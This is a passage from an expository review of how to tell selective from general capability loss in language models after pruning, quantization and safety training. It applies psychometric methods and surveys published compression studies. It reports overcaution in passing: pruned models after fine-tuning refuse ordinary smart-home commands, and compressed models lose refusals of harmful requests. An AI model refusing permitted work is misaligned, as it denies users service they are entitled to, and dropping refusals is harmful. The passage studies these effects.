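Reliability and difficulty both affect a test's discriminating power, and so the size of the gap it shows between models. Noise shrinks the gap. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions are so badly written that all models score the same on them, a 20-point gap on the sound questions becomes a 16-point gap overall. A test that is very easy or very hard for every model also leaves little room for a gap.

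### What a loss of one logit does to a score

In the formula for common-cause loss, a general loss lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, so its effect on accuracy depends on the test's difficulty. Log-odds are measured in logits, and losing one logit divides the odds by about 2.72. For a model at 95% accuracy, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 7:1, which lowers accuracy to 87.5%. At 60% accuracy, the odds fall from 1.5:1 to about 0.55:1, which lowers accuracy to 35.6%. The table shows the same loss on tests that differ only in difficulty.

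| Score before | Score after | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 1.03 |

The loss in points is largest near the middle of the scale, as Chapman and Chapman's account implies. A model that starts at 95% in mathematics and 60% in code would therefore show the pattern that worried the tester, even with no problem specific to code. If the tester counts errors instead, mathematics looks worse, because errors multiply by 2.5 on the mathematics test and by only 1.6 on the code test. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who claims that one ability declined more than another has to say which scale they used.

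Two tests with the same starting score can differ in how much the same loss of ability lowers that score. Suppose every question on one test has a 60% chance of a correct answer, while another test is half easy questions (95%) and half hard ones (25%), so that both start at 60%. After a loss of one logit on every question, the uniform test falls to 35.6% but the mixed test falls only to 49.2%, because its questions start farther from a 50% chance of a correct answer, where a small loss of ability lowers accuracy most.

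### Guessing levels

On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 60% to 45% reduces a model's margin above chance from 35 points to 20. The model keeps 20/35, or 57%, of its original performance above chance. On a test with written answers, where guessing scores almost nothing, the same fall leaves 45/60, or 75%.

The fall corresponds to an ability loss of about 0.88 logits on the four-option test and 0.61 on the written test, if both have a discrimination of 1. Multiple-choice tests therefore tend to hide damage. A one-logit loss lowers a 60% score to 43% on the four-option test and to 35.6% on the written test.

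The chance-corrected score, which is the fraction of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps, removes this distortion. Applying it to published compression results can change which domain appears to have lost the most. It does not remove the effect of difficulty. In the one-logit example, a model keeps 92% of its score on the easy written test and 59% on the harder one. The correction is also unstable near the guessing level. If a model starts at 30% on a four-option test, its margin is only 5 points, and a sampling error of 2 points is 40% of that margin. The correction also assumes that a model that does not know the answer picks evenly among all the options, but a model that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time.

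### Matching tests, and its limits

To avoid this problem, Chapman and Chapman proposed in 1973 that researchers match the two tests before comparing groups. The tests should have the same reliability and distribution of scores, and their items should have the same distribution of difficulty. Researchers should check the match using only healthy people. If they included patients, a real deficit in one ability would make that test look too hard, and they would swap in easier items until the deficit no longer showed.

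A tester could choose 200 mathematics problems and 200 programming problems so that undamaged reference models score about the same on both sets, then give both sets to the changed model. A general loss should lower both scores by about the same amount, so a difference between them would be much better evidence of a selective loss.

Discriminating power is hard to measure. In 1978 Chapman and Chapman suggested estimating it by true-score variance, the part of the spread in scores that does not come from measurement error. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) checked this with simulated tests of two groups whose abilities the researchers had set. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in the replicable ability scores. Two tests can therefore have the same true-score variance and still respond quite differently to a general loss.

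Green, Horan and Sugar (2012) warn in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?* that matching can also compromise construct validity, so a matched test may no longer measure what it should. If ordinary programming exercises are easier for reference models than ordinary mathematics problems, the tester can match the two only by using unusually hard code or unusually easy mathematics, and the result may not hold for everyday work. Green and colleagues add that critics often raise the generalized-deficit problem where it does not apply. For example, someone who wants to know only whether a new model writes worse code does not need a matched mathematics test.

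*Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (Baron and Treiman, 1980) identifies three problems, of which discriminating power is only one. Groups may also differ in their familiarity with the material, and a gap that appears to be in one ability may come from a broader or narrower one. Both problems have close counterparts in language models. A change that erodes memorized answers will lower scores most on the benchmark that leaked most into the training data, even if the benchmarks are matched for difficulty. GPT-4's drop in accepted code in 2023 came from how it formatted its answers, so comparison with a matched mathematics test would have made a formatting habit look like a selective loss of programming skill.

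Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, propose varying the conditions within a task so that damage to a particular process should produce a particular pattern of results. The most convincing patterns include a condition where the damage *improves* performance. For example, suppose a model is tested on a famous riddle and on a version altered so that the famous answer is wrong. A model that has lost its memory of riddles should do worse on the original and better on the altered version, because the familiar answer no longer misleads it. A loss of general ability would not produce that improvement.

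*Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, recommends the related technique of plotting performance against a graded property of the stimulus. A shallow curve indicates inconsistent performance. For a language model, one could plot addition accuracy against the number of digits. If the whole curve shifts toward fewer digits, the model can no longer add numbers as long as it could before, whereas a lower success rate at every length suggests a less specific problem, such as careless slips or faulty formatting.

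*Cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* (McCutcheon, Keefe and McGuire, 2023) describes it as unresolved whether the impairment is global or consists of separate deficits, and notes that existing tests may be unable to isolate specific processes. In patients who had never taken antipsychotic drugs, the deficit in processing speed was no larger than those in verbal or working memory. Some studies had identified speed as the worst-affected ability, but antipsychotic drugs slow patients down. The paper also reports that patients score about one standard deviation below healthy people in any one domain but about 1.5 below on composite scores. The composite gap is larger because people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel in an average, which makes the standard deviation smaller. A tester who compares an average of ten benchmarks in one domain with a single benchmark in another can get the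 same effect when measuring losses in standard deviations.

### Differences that rescaling can remove

Unlike clinicians, testers of language models can measure the same model before and after a change, but they still have to decide whether one loss is larger than another. In statistics, an *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when the harm done by a change depends on the task. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that many interactions depend on the scale of measurement.

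His example is a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another. The experimenter counts correct answers but wants to infer the quality of the information in memory, and usually knows only that better information produces more correct answers. Under one plausible curve linking information quality to correct answers, forgetting really is faster in that condition. Under another the rates are equal, and under a third it is slower. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because such a curve is steep in some places and flat in others. To compare losses directly, the experimenter needs an exact formula for converting the scores, like the one assumed in the one-logit table.

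*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a 100 km drive, going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but going at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time, although speed and travel time are both good measures of how fast the car goes.

An interaction is *removable* if it disappears under some monotone rescaling, which changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. The falls from 95% to 87.5% and from 60% to 35.6% form a removable interaction because both are one logit on the log-odds scale. A *crossover*, in which the order of two scores reverses, remains under every monotone rescaling.

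*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues more generally that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. When a model takes two tests before and after a change, the three effects are the average fall in score, the average gap between the tests, and half the difference between the two falls. In the one-logit example, these are about 16, 43 and 8 points. The third effect is the smallest, so the difference between the falls could be an artifact of the scale.

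Psychologists often compare scores of one kind, such as words recalled under different conditions, and can assume that one curve applies to all of them. A mathematics benchmark and a code benchmark each have their own curve because they differ in difficulty and discriminating power, so many more interactions are removable.

| Mathematics | Code | Removable if both tests share one curve? | Removable if each test has its own curve? |
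|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 87.5% | 60% → 35.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% → 70% | 80% → 50% | No | Yes |
| 80% → 50% | 70% → 60% | No | Yes |
| 80% → 70% | 60% → 65% | No | No |

In the second row both tests start at 80%, as they would after careful matching. If the tests have the same curve, no rescaling can make the two falls equal, because the fall from 80% to 50% includes the whole fall from 80% to 70%. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this type "borderline" because it depends on the two starting scores being exactly equal, and failing to find a difference between them does not prove that there is none. If the code test has a steeper curve, the same loss of ability can still explain both falls.

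In the third row, mathematics starts above code and ends below it. A single cause could produce this crossover if the curve for mathematics is steeper. Only the last row rules out a single cause whatever the two curves look like, because the change raises one score and lowers the other. So a reversal in the ranking of the tasks is not enough to rule out a single cause; the ranking of the *models* has to depend on the task.

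Even when two scores move in opposite directions, the second cause need not be a change in ability. GPT-4's scores on prime numbers and Wikipedia searches did this in 2023, but much of each change came from how the model wrote its answers.

Genuine crossovers are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions, of which they classified only four as impossible to remove. They also showed examples to 100 students and academics, mostly psychologists, and only four recognized that the removable interaction was removable.

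The choice of scale has also changed conclusions in other research. People judge statements they have seen before as more likely to be true, and the effect seems strongest for statements of middling plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found that, on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds, repetition could have the same effect on every statement. Ambiguous statements may therefore show the largest change in percentage points only because they start near 50%. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether an interaction in noisy data is removable by a change of scale.

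### State-trace analysis

With only two versions of a model, a tester has to hope for a crossover. State-trace analysis uses many versions. The tester plots each version as a point, with its mathematics score on one axis and its code score on the other, and asks whether a single rising curve can pass through all the points. Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, gives the reasoning, here restated for two benchmarks. Suppose one ability θ determines both the mathematics score *M* and the code score *C*, and neither score ever falls as θ rises. By the chain rule,

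$$\frac{dC}{dM} = \frac{dC}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dM} \ge 0.$$

So if one version scores higher than another in mathematics but lower in code, and both differences are larger than chance would explain, a single ability cannot account for both results. In the invented example below, a tester has compressed a model to three different degrees.

| Version | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
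| Light compression | 74% | 66% |
| Medium compression | 66% | 50% |
| Heavy compression | 55% | 32% |

The tester then tests a retrained version of the same model, which scores 70% in mathematics and 40% in code. Its mathematics score is 4 points higher than the medium-compression version's, but its code score is 10 points lower, so no rising curve fits both versions. If the retrained model had scored 58% in code, its scores would have fallen between those of the light- and medium-compression versions, and the tester would have no evidence of a second cause.

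This is a stricter check than correlation. Titz moves one point in a small example so that the points no longer rise together, but the correlation drops only from 0.96 to 0.89, and a factor analysis would still suggest one dimension.

State-trace analysis also assumes less than the logistic formula. Titz points out that nobody can check the exact shape of the curve relating ability to score without already knowing the ability. State-trace analysis assumes only that more ability never lowers a score. This is reasonable for mathematics and code, but it fails for tendencies such as caution. If a retrained model loses code points because it has started refusing requests, the plot will correctly show a second cause, but that cause will not be a loss of programming ability.

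The price of such weak assumptions is low power, especially in three situations.

- *All the versions lie on one path.* Suppose retraining erodes code three times as fast as mathematics, and the tester measures the model at ten points during that retraining. Both scores fall steadily, so the ten points form a perfect rising curve even though the loss is selective. The plot becomes informative only when it includes another kind of damage.
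- *The ranges do not overlap.* If the retrained model scored 50% in mathematics and 10% in code, it would lie below every compressed version on both axes. A rising curve could simply bend down to reach it.
- *The reference points are too far apart.* At 70% in mathematics, any code score between 50% and 66% fits between medium and light compression. A moderate selective loss can hide in that gap, and noise or scores near the floor or ceiling widen it further.

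Two separate curves do not show which kind of damage is selective. If compression harmed code unusually badly, a retraining that harmed everything evenly would seem to protect code. The tester needs several kinds of damage and more than two tasks to decide between these explanations.

### Do language models have one general ability?

If a single ability determined all benchmark scores, selective losses would be impossible and most of this checking would be unnecessary. Researchers have looked for such an ability by comparing the scores of many models, often using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

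In the data behind its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the first component explains about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark. The second component separates agentic tasks from vision tests and advanced mathematics. It distinguishes Claude models, but it barely exceeds what random data would produce.

Epoch AI found that rank correlations between benchmarks are nearly as high across categories as within them, which also suggests that much of the variation is shared. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

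Other analyses find an even larger first component. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers recent leading models, it explains 79.4% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supports keeping only one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human test batteries. The share seems to shrink among newer models. On four benchmarks, it was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, this is weak evidence because the newer group contained only four models.

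The number of factors also depends on the scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models, and a comparison with random data suggested five factors. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. After a logit transformation, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominance of one factor was largely a product of the percentage scale. This does not happen in every dataset. In *One Capability or Many?*, the same kind of transformation increased the share of the first component.

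Model size explains part of the general factor. In the leaderboard data, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After controlling for parameter count, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers optimize for well-known benchmarks. Any of these factors would make scores rise together even without a single underlying ability.

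A stronger correlation would not show how damage affects a single model. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes stacks of identical blocks, whose weight rises in exact proportion to their height. Height and weight are still different properties. Hollowing out the blocks in one stack would make it lighter but no shorter, and no amount of data on intact stacks could rule that out. Retraining or compression may likewise change one model in ways that no comparison of undamaged models would reveal.

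People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet a stroke can destroy a person's speech and leave much of their reasoning intact. Abilities that correlate across models may likewise degrade separately, so experiments that damage individual models and measure many tasks are better evidence about degradation than any correlation between models. Wang and Bagci's study used this method and found a largely common order of fragility for tasks with short answers.

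## Pruned, quantized and randomly damaged models

Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage to each of eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They increased each kind of damage in steps. Four kinds were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, switching off random neurons and deleting random layers. The other three were compression methods used in practice. Wanda and SparseGPT prune weights, and GPTQ quantizes them. All three use sample text to choose changes that should do little harm.

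After each dose, the researchers tested the model on 16 short-answer tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities and answering science questions. They posed each task in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the answer alone, writing it inside a JSON object, and writing it twice with a comma in between. For the main tests, they fixed their predictions and pass marks in dated documents beforehand, but some later tests reused existing outputs.

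### One strength of damage, many fragilities

The analysis uses the chance-corrected score. If *a*(0) is the intact model's accuracy on a task, *a*(*d*) its accuracy at dose *d*, and κ the guessing level, then

$$c(d) = \frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa} \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}.$$

*h* is again the common strength of the damage, and *n* is the fragility, which varies with both the task and the answer format.

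Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option test with a fragility of 0.5, and 90% on a written test with a fragility of 2. Guessing would score 25% on the first test and nothing on the second. After damage of strength 0.4, the model keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its 60-point margin over guessing on the first test, so it scores 74%. On the second it keeps exp(−0.8), or 45%, of its margin and scores 40%. The same damage therefore lowers the first score by 11 points and the second by 50. A tester who knew both fragilities could infer the damage strength from the 74% score and predict a score of 40% on the written test. If the model scored only 20% there, the 20-point difference would need another explanation.

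The logistic formula for common-cause loss also multiplies one damage value by each task's sensitivity, but it applies the product to the log-odds. The two formulas give differently shaped curves, so a pattern that fits one may not fit the other exactly.

For a single model under a single kind of damage, the exponential formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the scores. If the tasks' fragilities under two kinds of damage correlate, the tasks fail in a similar order under both. Within a model, the fragilities under two random damages had a median correlation of 0.90. Fragilities under compression correlated at 0.875 with those under random damage, even though compression spares the weights that matter most on the sample text. To check whether a few extreme tasks produced this agreement, Wang and Bagci removed the three most robust tasks and the most fragile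 one. The correlation fell to 0.73, but shuffling the task labels rarely produced one above 0.18.

When the researchers used the fragilities to predict a compressed model's accuracy, their typical error was 11 to 12 points, above their target of 10. However, two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by about 12 points, so the target probably could not be met. Fragilities from other model families predicted accuracy almost as well as the model's own.

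Most of these results come from a wide range of doses, but developers usually compress a model only lightly before release. Among compressed models that kept at least 85% of their ability, the correlation between predicted and actual order was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.65.

### What fails first

Three properties, all measurable on the intact model or its likely training data, predict which answers fail first.

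*Answer margin* is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with small margins failed earlier in every model, and margin explained a median of 63% of the variance in how early tasks failed. It predicted this better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of the seven models compared. If a model starts at 95% accuracy on two tasks but has a much smaller margin on one, it will fail that task sooner.

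Wang and Bagci give a reason. Damage adds a random disturbance of typical size σ to each margin, and an answer survives as long as its margin is larger than the disturbance. Survival then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, where μ is the task's typical margin. The one-strength formula also requires the logarithm of the score to split into a task part times a damage part. A function of a ratio can split this way only if it is a power law, so

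$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}.$$

The median estimate of β was 1.95, so halving a task's margin makes the task almost four times as fragile. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the exponent's size is much less certain than the finding that smaller margins make tasks more fragile.

Within a task, facts with rarer answers failed earlier. The researchers measured frequency by counting how often each answer appears in an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. Among facts that the intact model knew, the median correlation between answer frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. It was only 0.08 when the model just had to copy a code from the prompt. Compressed models therefore tend to lose rare diagnoses before common ones, and a benchmark that mostly tests common knowledge will understate that loss.

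*Answer format* had the largest effect. Under random damage, writing a bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing among candidates, writing it in JSON 2.5 times, and writing it twice about 8 times. Much of this was broken formatting. When a damaged model failed at writing an answer twice, it gave the right answer 69% of the time if asked for it once. In function calling, where a model must name a software function and its inputs in an exact form, 68% of the errors that damage caused were format failures, and 77% of those contained the right function and inputs, so about half of the apparent loss was formatting alone. If tool use collapses after compression, developers should check whether the rejected calls contain the right function and inputs before concluding that the model has forgotten how to use tools.

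### Where the common order fails

The order in which models lose tasks did not transfer between models under GPTQ. Fragilities in different models correlated at 0.92 and 0.93 for the two pruning methods, but at 0.10 for GPTQ. This result rests on only six pairs of models, and fragilities borrowed from random damage still predicted accuracy after GPTQ to within 12 points. Even so, one model's losses under GPTQ can't be assumed to show which tasks another will lose first.

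The order also did not hold up on longer tasks. Wang and Bagci gave four models multi-step arithmetic, programming, instruction-following and function-calling tasks, then compared noise with Wanda pruning. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order, short of the 12 the researchers had required. In three of the four models, multi-step arithmetic was more fragile under pruning than under noise. This may be a sign of selective degradation, since pruning seems to harm long reasoning more than its general strength would predict. Either way, the result for short answers can't be used to dismiss a reported loss in mathematical reasoning or code.

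The location of the damage may matter too. Random damage spreads through the whole network, but deleting a run of consecutive late layers from Qwen2.5-7B produced an order unrelated to the order under noise (−0.04). This comparison was possible in only three models, and the other two showed partial agreement.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* that compression changed mathematics, code and question answering "in no fixed order" across twelve models. They measured how much probability a model gives to each token of a reference answer, which can change without altering the answer the model writes. In their more controlled tests on the Pythia family, as pruning increased, mathematics and code followed the same curve, each with its own scale, which is the pattern a single strength of damage produces. Question answering didn't fit this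 pattern because light pruning sometimes improved it, which no positive fragility allows.

### Earlier claims of selective loss

Wang and Bagci re-examined 20 published studies of damaged models and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of the 13, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format. They read some values off graphs, with errors of up to three points, but many of the changes were much larger than that.

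Du and colleagues found that longer inputs lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but by only 20 on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. After correction for guessing, MMLU had lost 70% of its above-chance score and GSM8K had lost 48%. Marchisio and colleagues reported that quantization harms mathematics most, but the same correction removed that gap in three of five settings. Li and colleagues reported a similar gap for 3-bit weights. It nearly vanished in the smallest and largest models but remained in the middle one, where arithmetic lost 34% and MMLU lost 17%.

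Two claims that some abilities are more fragile than others held up when the tasks compared shared a format. Gromov and colleagues removed a fifth of a model's layers, and its GSM8K score fell from 50% to about 11% while its MMLU score stayed level, even when the model wrote out its reasoning on both. Liu and colleagues found that quantization damages harder mathematics before easier mathematics. These differences in fragility are real, but they don't show selective degradation, because a common cause should also make harder tasks with smaller margins fail first.

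Subtracting the guessing level also changes a newer conclusion, from *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning degrades. The paper divides each compressed model's score by the original model's score without this correction. The table applies it to the paper's published scores for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K needs no correction because the model writes its answers instead of choosing from options.

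| Compression | MMLU kept, uncorrected | MMLU kept, corrected | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half of all weights removed | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, half of all weights removed | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Wanda, two of every four weights removed | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights removed | 46% | 9% | 12% |
| Minitron-Depth | 99% | 99% | 39% |

With half of all weights removed, knowledge still does better, though by less than it first seemed. Under the stricter pattern of removing two in every four weights, the advantage disappears. Uncorrected scores can also overstate how much reasoning remains. On a graduate-level science test that von Rad and colleagues count as reasoning, Wanda pruning appears to preserve 70% of the score, but the score falls from 33% to 23%, which is below the guessing level. The clear exception is Minitron-Depth, which Nvidia made by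 deleting half of a model's layers and training the rest to imitate the original. Its gap between knowledge and arithmetic is just as large after the correction.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 compression methods and found that strong compression can leave a larger fraction of the original accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about popular ones. This seems to contradict the finding that rare answers fail first, but Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the subject, not the answer. When Wang and Bagci tested questions about capitals and held the capital's frequency constant, the country's frequency had no consistent effect. Wang and Bagci also counted only facts that the intact model knew. Without that restriction, a few lucky guesses can make up much of a low starting score on obscure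 questions, and guesses may survive damage better than knowledge does. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not test it on Wu and colleagues' data.

### Three bits per weight, and three possible weights

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, made 76 quantized versions of ten models, tested them on 11 benchmarks and corrected the scores for guessing. At 4 bits per weight, models of 7 billion parameters or more usually kept over 90% of their above-chance scores. At 2 bits, the Qwen3 models they tested kept less than 10%, whatever their size. Retention varied most across tasks at 3 bits, where the quantization method also made a large difference. Llama-3-8B kept 39% overall when the researchers rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value, and 89% with a more careful method called SPQR.

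When quantized to 3 bits, models kept more of their performance on commonsense tasks than on knowledge or reasoning tasks in all 25 combinations of model and method that Zhou and colleagues list for their main comparison. Test format may explain part of this difference, because all the commonsense benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the other two groups each include a test with written answers. Models kept more of their performance on knowledge than on reasoning in 15 combinations, and the reverse was true in the other 10. A general claim that quantization destroys either one first would therefore be wrong about a large share of these models.

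Their analysis of the models' internal signals suggests why a common order holds only approximately. They split the signal-to-noise ratio in each part of the network, measured in decibels, into three terms:

$$\text{SNR} = M + S - N.$$

*M* measures the size of the weights relative to the rounding errors, and is the same for every task. *S* measures how strongly a task activates the original weights, and *N* how strongly it activates the errors. Arithmetic problems had the lowest ratio of *S* to *N* among the three kinds of text tested, mainly because they activated the errors more strongly. *M* therefore behaves like a strength of damage shared by all tasks, and *S* and *N* like each task's sensitivity to it. But *N* also depends on the quantization method, so two methods that damage the weights equally can harm different tasks.

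Ternary quantization is an extreme form of quantization in which every weight in the converted layers takes one of three values. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted a small Qwen model of 752 million parameters and retrained it on 72.4 million tokens. The converted model scored 23% on MMLU, but it answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so the score mostly measured how often "A" was correct. On three other benchmarks, it scored 63 to 70% by giving the same answer every time, because one label was much more common than the other. The original model got exactly the same scores on those three, which makes it look as if the conversion preserved everything.

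To exclude such cases, Malik and colleagues counted a task only if accuracy was two standard errors above both random guessing and always choosing the most common label. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, also had to exceed chance by that margin. Ten tasks passed, and on these the converted model averaged 77% of the original's score. This average is inflated because it leaves out the tasks on which the converted model failed the check and includes the score expected from guessing. Subtracting the guessing score for each task lowers the average to about 54%.

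The bias toward "A" masked little, if any, intact knowledge. Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct MMLU answer from the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 44% on the original model and 26% on the converted one (chance is 25%). Further fine-tuning of the converted model made its answer letters much more varied but didn't raise accuracy above chance. These results are good evidence that the knowledge was either gone or stored in a form that a simple classifier could not detect. They don't show that rounding the weights destroyed it permanently, because the researchers tried only one amount of retraining, and more might have recovered some of it.

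### Refusal and bias after compression

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Function calling and arithmetic scores fell to at most 7% of their original values in all four. Six capabilities seemed to fail in almost the same order across the models, with an agreement of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but correcting for guessing lowered the agreement to 0.62. Llama's knowledge score, for example, was 76% of its original value before the correction, but that was no better than chance.

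The four models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe requests before the deletions and 29 to 51% afterwards. The drop matters to anyone deploying such a model, but it is weak evidence that damage affects safety more than other capabilities. Dhoka and colleagues also measured how often the models answered harmless requests, and combined the two rates into one score. After correction, that score was on average among the two most robust of the six capability scores. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the start, so a garbled reply to a dangerous request counted as compliance. They did not check whether the replies were harmful.

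A short period of retraining after pruning could raise or lower refusal rates. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored much of that caution, while a mixture without them produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) reports that heavily pruned models refused too many ordinary smart-home commands after fine-tuning. A test that used only unsafe requests would miss changes in how often a model refuses harmless ones.

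*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the best candidate for a loss that a common cause doesn't fully explain. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and precision it tested, text quality stayed level or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, GPTQ raised a small Llama model's quality score by 8 points and lowered its refusal rate by 68 points. A single cause that lowers every score cannot produce these opposite changes.

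The second cause may still have little to do with safety in particular. The quality score measures a text's similarity to a reference answer, so it can rise when a model changes its length or style. A model's tendency to refuse can also change without any loss of its ability to recognize harm, and Kadadekar scored refusal only on harmful requests. Whatever the cause, good text quality after quantization does not show that a model still refuses what it used to refuse.

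Compression can also change the direction of a model's answers without changing an average score. Wu and colleagues found that a compressed model could favour stereotypes more for some demographic groups and less for others while its overall bias score stayed stable.

### A profile of fragility as the null hypothesis

When someone claims that compression or retraining has damaged one domain, a profile of task fragilities measured under random damage is a more demanding null hypothesis than equal loss. For short answers, the profile is accurate enough to reveal large departures, but its typical error of 11 to 12 points is too large to show whether a single task has lost 5 points more than predicted. For long reasoning and code, a tester would first have to show that fragilities stay stable across several kinds of damage to the model in question.

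The *UniComp* scores allow a rough test of whether a single strength of damage can explain a model's losses on both GSM8K and MMLU. In five pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B where both scores stayed well above the guessing level, GSM8K was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fragile as MMLU. Minitron-Depth kept 39% of its GSM8K score. If a single strength of damage explained both losses, its MMLU score should have fallen from 61% to between 42% and 46%, but it stayed at 61%. The difference is far larger than the profile's usual error. Nvidia retrained this model after pruning it, so the most likely explanation is that the retraining restored academic knowledge much better than multi-step arithmetic.

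## What safety and preference training costs in mathematics, code and structured tasks

Safety and preference training aim to change how a model behaves, whereas compression aims to make it smaller. In both cases, any loss in mathematics or code is a side effect. Safety and preference training could easily hurt some tasks more than others. For example, a model that learns to refuse in one line may stop writing the long calculations that mathematics requires. Researchers have measured large losses after safety training, but most of these losses look less specific to one domain after adjusting for difficulty, guessing and answer length.

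### Early evidence from preference training

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, reported that the training lowered scores on several standard language benchmarks. Mixing some of the original pre-training objective into RLHF reduced these drops. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam scores before and after RLHF and found almost no difference on average.

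Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked capability loss during training. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. Then, in repeated rounds, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores in French-to-English translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell.

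A single declining ability cannot explain why one score rose while the others fell during that early stretch. The second cause may have been a change in style. The translation and reading scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, so a model that has learned to write longer answers can score lower without understanding less.

The best remedy in these experiments was simple. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the researchers used a mixture of the two:

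$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

For a given reward, this averaging kept more of the old skills than nearly every alternative Lin and colleagues tried, including early stopping and penalties on large weight changes. It also did better on two of three benchmarks than retraining on old data, even when the retraining used four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. They suggest that this text was too small a sample, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

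### The safety tax in reasoning models

Later studies turned to reasoning models and to mathematics and code, which Lin and colleagues had not tested. *Safety Tax* used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same Qwen model, and fine-tuned each with five passes over 1,000 safety examples and no other data.

The experiment compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The other set, from *SafeChain* (2025), has long and varied reasoning before each answer. The table gives the results for the main model, s1.1-32B. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems, MATH500 has 500 somewhat easier ones, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options.

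| Version | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 0.8% |

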